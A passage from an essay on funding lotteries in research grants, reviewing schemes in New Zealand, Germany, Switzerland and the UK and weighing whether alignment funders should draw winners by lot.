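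Reviewers also can't judge from one method how often early results in alignment hold up, especially when its sharp rise and fall in reputation makes it a better story than methods that quietly worked or never attracted attention. To estimate a general rate, someone would have to list the promising new methods from a single year without knowing how they turned out, then check a few years later whether each one did what it was supposed to do.

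## Funding lotteries

When reviewers can't tell which of several good proposals will turn out best, a funder can draw lots among them. In this method, called partial randomisation, experts check the quality of every proposal and only those that pass enter the draw. Funders in at least nine countries have tried it, mostly for small or exploratory grants.

Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, distinguish three versions:

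- Some funders, such as the Swiss National Science Foundation, rank proposals as usual and draw lots only among those tied at the funding line.
- Others, such as Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, let a panel choose some of the winners and draw the rest from a pool of good proposals.
- The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy draw all their winners from the proposals that pass a quality threshold.

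They knew of no funder that had ever drawn lots without any review.

### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are worth up to NZ$150,000 and support early ideas that might transform a field. Under the council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), three assessors read each application without knowing whose it is. They vote on whether it is potentially transformative, viable and likely to advance Māori health. The council randomly orders the applications that win a majority on all three points, then offers grants from the top of the list until the money runs out.

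Reviewers still rejected most applications. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) reported in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* that the council received 394 applications from 2013 to 2019, and reviewers turned down 308. Of the 86 that passed, 56 won grants and 30 lost the draw. In 2016 and 2018 the council could afford to fund every application that passed, so the draw made no difference.

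Liu and colleagues also surveyed the applicants, 39% of whom replied. Of these, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants and 25% did not, but they were almost evenly split on using one for other kinds of grant. Among applicants who knew their results, 78% of the winners approved, compared with 44% of those the reviewers had rejected.

The draw also made it possible to measure the effect of the grants, because only luck separated winners from losers. In an ordinary competition, winners may do better afterwards because they had better proposals. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, describes a study that followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39, so the result is consistent with anything from a one-third cut in output to a 39% increase. The study also can't show whether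 reviewers would have picked better winners, because nobody ranked the applications in the pool.

### The Volkswagen Foundation's double selection

The Volkswagen Foundation ran a better test of its reviewers. Its Experiment! programme offered up to €120,000 for bold ideas in science and engineering, and applicants submitted an anonymous outline of at most 1,000 words. Walsweer, in *Give Chance a Chance*, describes the first draw, in autumn 2017. Staff shortlisted 119 of 594 applications. A jury of eight rejected 34 of these and chose 17 to fund, including one that a juror selected against the others' votes by using a "wild card". The foundation then put all 85 acceptable proposals, including the jury's 17, into a drum and drew 17. Five of those were also jury choices, so 29 projects won grants.

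Because the jury's favourites were also in the draw, the drawn projects were a random sample of all the projects the jury considered acceptable, so the foundation could compare the jury's judgement with chance. According to Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, 60% of projects in each group led to publications, and the groups didn't differ in patent applications either. The foundation concluded that the lottery had not lowered quality.

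That conclusion is too strong for so few projects. If the jury's scores had a correlation of 0.2 with project outcomes, the top-scoring fifth of the pool would do about 0.28 standard deviations better, on average, than projects drawn by lot. Detecting a gap that small would take roughly 200 projects in each group, but the programme funded only 183 in total, some before the draws began. Still, the results make it unlikely that the jury was much better than chance at choosing among acceptable proposals.

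Women led one in six funded projects before 2017 and one in four with the draw, which was in line with their share of applications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) links this to the larger number of early-career winners, more of whom are women. Some jurors had doubts at first, but all came to favour the process, and the foundation received no complaints from applicants.

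### Switzerland's draw for near-ties

According to *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (Trentacosti, 2021), the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots since 2019. In 2022 it combined the draw with a statistical ranking proposed in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021). The method treats each panel member's vote as a noisy measurement and estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. Suppose there is money for ten grants. A proposal that probably ranks between 2nd and 7th gets one. If one proposal probably ranks between 7th and 14th and another between 9th and 16th, the votes aren't enough to tell which belongs in the top ten, so both go into the draw.

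Few proposals are close enough to need a draw. In a simulation with 181 fellowship applications from 2020, only two of five panels had a group that needed one. In separate simulations, Feliciani and colleagues found that draws among near-ties hardly differ from ordinary review in fairness or in how well they follow the panel's judgement. A draw is an honest way to settle a tie and spares the panel a pointless argument. But the panel still has to review every proposal, and there seem to be no published results on how projects chosen by draw turned out.

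### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, gives grants of up to £10,000. Since 2022, its Fellows have checked only whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the academy has picked the winners at random from those that do. About 60% pass. The academy reports that it made 212 awards from 1,200 applications in 2025, so an applicant who passed had roughly a 30% chance of getting a grant.

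The clearest effect has been on the number of applicants, which rose by about 70%, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (2025), Thomas, Barnett and Emond tested whether the lottery was responsible by comparing the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships. They estimated that about 500 more people applied each year after the change. Emond works for the academy, but the size of the increase is hard to dispute.

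Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. Their share of awards therefore rose almost entirely because their share of applications rose, not because the choice among applicants became fairer. Some of the remaining gap may arise at the threshold, where people still decide.

The academy also hoped to save assessors' and applicants' time. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, said the burden on reviewers had fallen, but the academy gave no figures. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round, so the total workload falls only if each one takes at least 45% less time. The academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because the grants last up to two years and it couldn't yet judge the research they had paid for.

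### A draw before the review

A German foundation for innovation in higher education saved far more time by holding its lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the foundation's Freiraum programme in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. In 2024, the programme received 6,033 expressions of interest of up to 1,500 characters each. The foundation drew 500 of the eligible ones at random and invited those applicants to write full proposals. It received 461, and reviewers chose 152 to share €50 million.

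Luebber and colleagues estimated that the whole process cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone had been free to submit a full proposal. The second figure depends on what applicants said they would have done. Women received a larger share of the grants than in 2022, when the programme reviewed proposals in the order they arrived. That rule may have put women at a disadvantage, so the increase doesn't show how a lottery compares with ordinary review.

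The early draw saves money, but it means reviewers never see most of the ideas. If their judgement has a validity of 0.2, choosing 152 of 461 proposals gains about 0.22 standard deviations of quality, while choosing the same number from all the eligible applicants would gain about 0.46. The €8.9 million saved comes to about €59,000 per funded project. On these figures, the early draw is worthwhile only if one standard deviation of quality is worth less than about €240,000, or three-quarters of the average grant. That is plausible for new teaching methods, but much less so in a field where a few projects produce most of the value.

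### The arguments for drawing lots

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a lottery for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Reviewers would identify the best 20% to 30% of applications, and a computer would draw the winners from that group until the money ran out. Losing applications could enter the next draw, four months later, without being rewritten.

Fang and Casadevall argued mainly that reviewers can recognise infeasible or badly conceived proposals but can't rank the good ones. They concluded that the system was already "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". They cited an Australian study which concluded that 59% of funded grants could have missed out because of random variation in scores. The problem grows as funding gets scarcer, because one unenthusiastic reviewer can then be enough to get a proposal rejected.

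That claim is slightly too strong. In their own reanalysis of NIH data, described earlier, scores within the top fifth still correlated at about 0.09 with later productivity. A funder that took the better-scoring half of that group would gain about 0.07 standard deviations in productivity over a draw. This advantage is very small, and Fang and Casadevall thought a draw's greater fairness mattered more.

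Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inefficiencies of scientific funding*, made a different argument, about the time applicants spend. They treated a grant competition as a contest in which researchers work on proposals for a chance to win funding. When money is scarce, applicants have to show that their good ideas are better than their rivals' good ideas. Everyone works harder on proposals, but the funder still supports the same amount of research.

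Applicants in the New Zealand survey spent a median of ten days on an application, and there were seven applications for every grant. That is about 70 days of writing per grant, even though the form was short.

A lottery should reduce this effort by making the last improvements to a proposal less valuable. In a ranking, a little extra polish can move a proposal above the cutoff and win the grant. If the funder instead draws a quarter of the proposals that pass a threshold, the same polish gains only a one-in-four chance of a grant. The threshold is also lower than the ranking's cutoff, so fewer applicants need the polish to reach it. Marginal Revolution's *How to reform scientific grants?* (2019) quotes an example in which the funder draws from the top 40%.

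In New Zealand, however, 75% of respondents said the lottery had made no difference to how long they spent on their applications, and only 16% said they had spent less time. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only 22% of applications got into the draw, so applicants still had to beat most of their rivals. Measuring how long the British Academy's applicants spend would be a better test, because its threshold is much lower.

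Gross and Bergstrom thought funders could also reduce the waste by rewarding past research instead of proposals. They suggested a partial lottery for early-career researchers and awards based on past work for senior ones (University of Washington, 2019).

### What a draw gives up

The most common objection is that a lottery throws away what reviewers know. Suppose a fund can support 10 of 100 proposals, and its reviewers' scores have a validity of 0.2. By the selection formula given earlier, the options compare as follows:

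| How the fund chooses ten | Average gain over chance (standard deviations) | Chance of funding the single best proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Draw from the top 50 | 0.16 | 14% |
| Draw from the top 20 | 0.28 | 18% |
| Take the top 5, draw 5 from the next 45 | 0.27 | 19% |
| Take the top 8, draw 2 from the next 4 | 0.35 | 21% |
| Take the top 10 | 0.35 | 21% |

Drawing winners at random from the top half of proposals loses more than half of the gain from reviewing, while drawing only among near-ties loses almost none. A funder that wants to learn how good its judgement is can let the panel pick five winners and draw the other five by lot, which still keeps about three-quarters of the gain.

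The lost gain matters more when grants are larger. Suppose each grant is worth $100,000, and a project one standard deviation better than another is worth $100,000 more. Taking the top ten instead of drawing ten from the top half adds 0.19 × 10 × $100,000, or $190,000. Spread over 100 proposals, that would justify up to $1,900 of extra reviewing for each, or 19 hours at $100 an hour. If the grants and the difference in value were both $10,000, it would justify less than two hours. So the British Academy may well be right to draw lots for its small grants, while a funder making large alignment grants should usually pay for more careful review.

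A lottery saves money on review only if checking which proposals meet a threshold costs less than ranking them. If a fund collects the same scores either way, it pays for a full review and then ignores some of the results.

Favouritism is a better reason to accept the loss. Suppose ten of the 100 applicants are friends of the reviewers, no better than the rest, and friendship raises their scores by half a standard deviation. If the fund takes the top ten, a friend is 2.2 times as likely as a stranger to win. If it draws ten at random from the top half, a friend is 1.4 times as likely. The draw makes the friends' advantage much smaller but doesn't remove it, because friends still reach the top half more easily. In a field as small as alignment, that might also persuade more strangers to apply.

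### Prestige and weak applications

Some critics worry that a grant won by luck will carry less prestige. Gerhard Fischerauer, a professor with a Volkswagen Foundation grant, told a conference in 2022 that nobody at the University of Bayreuth seemed to care how the foundation had chosen it. But Dagmar Simon, who helped evaluate the programme, attributed this to the foundation's reputation and thought a lottery run by a lesser-known funder might have been received less well.

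The lower prestige of a lottery grant may have advantages. If later funders know that a grant came from a draw, they are less likely to see it as a sign of talent, which should weaken the Matthew effect described earlier. A lottery may also make rejection hurt less. In the eighteenth century, the University of Basel drew professors by lot from a shortlist of three so strong candidates could apply without fear of losing face. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that the British Academy's chief executive has seen greater acceptance among rejected applicants.

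A lottery might also attract weak proposals from people hoping to get lucky. Applications to the British Academy rose, but the share passing the threshold has stayed at around 60%. Either the new applicants are about as good as the old ones or assessors have become more lenient, and the published figures can't show which. A funder can discourage careless applications by allowing only one per person in each round, as New Zealand does for lead investigators.

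### Who sets the threshold

A lottery spares non-specialists from ranking technical proposals, which they can't do, but someone must still judge which proposals are good enough. In all five schemes, expert reviewers made that decision, and the quality of the winners depends heavily on it.

Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are sound. A fund that draws ten at random will get two sound ones on average. If non-specialists screen the proposals first and pass 60% of the sound ones and 50% of the others, the pool will contain 12 sound and 40 unsound proposals, and a draw of ten will include 2.3 sound ones on average. If specialists do the screening and pass 90% of the sound proposals and 30% of the others, the average rises to 4.3.

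A non-specialist can still run the lottery and check practical matters, such as whether the budget covers the work and whether the team can get the data it needs. Specialists should judge whether a proposal is technically sound enough to enter the lottery. Two or three of them could say whether they see a reason it can't work, which is easier than scoring it. Reviewers agree much more often about poor applications than about excellent ones, so these answers should be more dependable than a ranking.

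### Projects that could do harm

A lottery makes sense only if the funder would be content to support anything in the pool. But some alignment projects could speed up dangerous capabilities or publish methods that help attackers. If two of the 50 proposals in a pool would do serious harm, a random draw of ten has a 36% chance of including at least one of them.

Ranking is safer than a lottery only if reviewers mark harmful projects down, and they may not do so when scoring for quality. Work that makes AI systems more capable can be technically impressive, so it might even score well. A fund needs a separate check for harm before it chooses winners, whether by ranking or by lottery.

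That check should give a lot of weight to a single objection. Suppose each of three reviewers independently notices a harmful project half the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 5% of the time. At least one of them will object to 88% of the harmful projects and 14% of the harmless ones. The fund could hold back any proposal that receives an objection for discussion and let the rest enter the draw. Without such a check, the Volkswagen Foundation's wild card would be dangerous here, because it lets the most optimistic reviewer overrule everyone who sees a problem.

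### Whether alignment funders have drawn lots

There is no clear example of an alignment funder using a lottery. None appears among the 11 funders that Feliciani and colleagues list, and the published procedures of Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the UK Alignment Project don't mention one. A smaller funder may have tried it without attracting notice. (The "donor lotteries" that some effective altruists have run are different. Donors pool their money, and the winner decides where all of it goes.)

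One reason may be that alignment funders have often been short of excellent proposals as well as money. A fund that can afford every proposal above its threshold doesn't need a lottery, as happened in New Zealand in 2016 and 2018. A large round with many similar proposals near the cutoff would be a better place to try one. The UK Alignment Project, for example, chose 60 of 101 shortlisted applications. It could have funded the best 50, picked the other ten by lottery from the next 20, and compared the ten winners with the ten that missed out.
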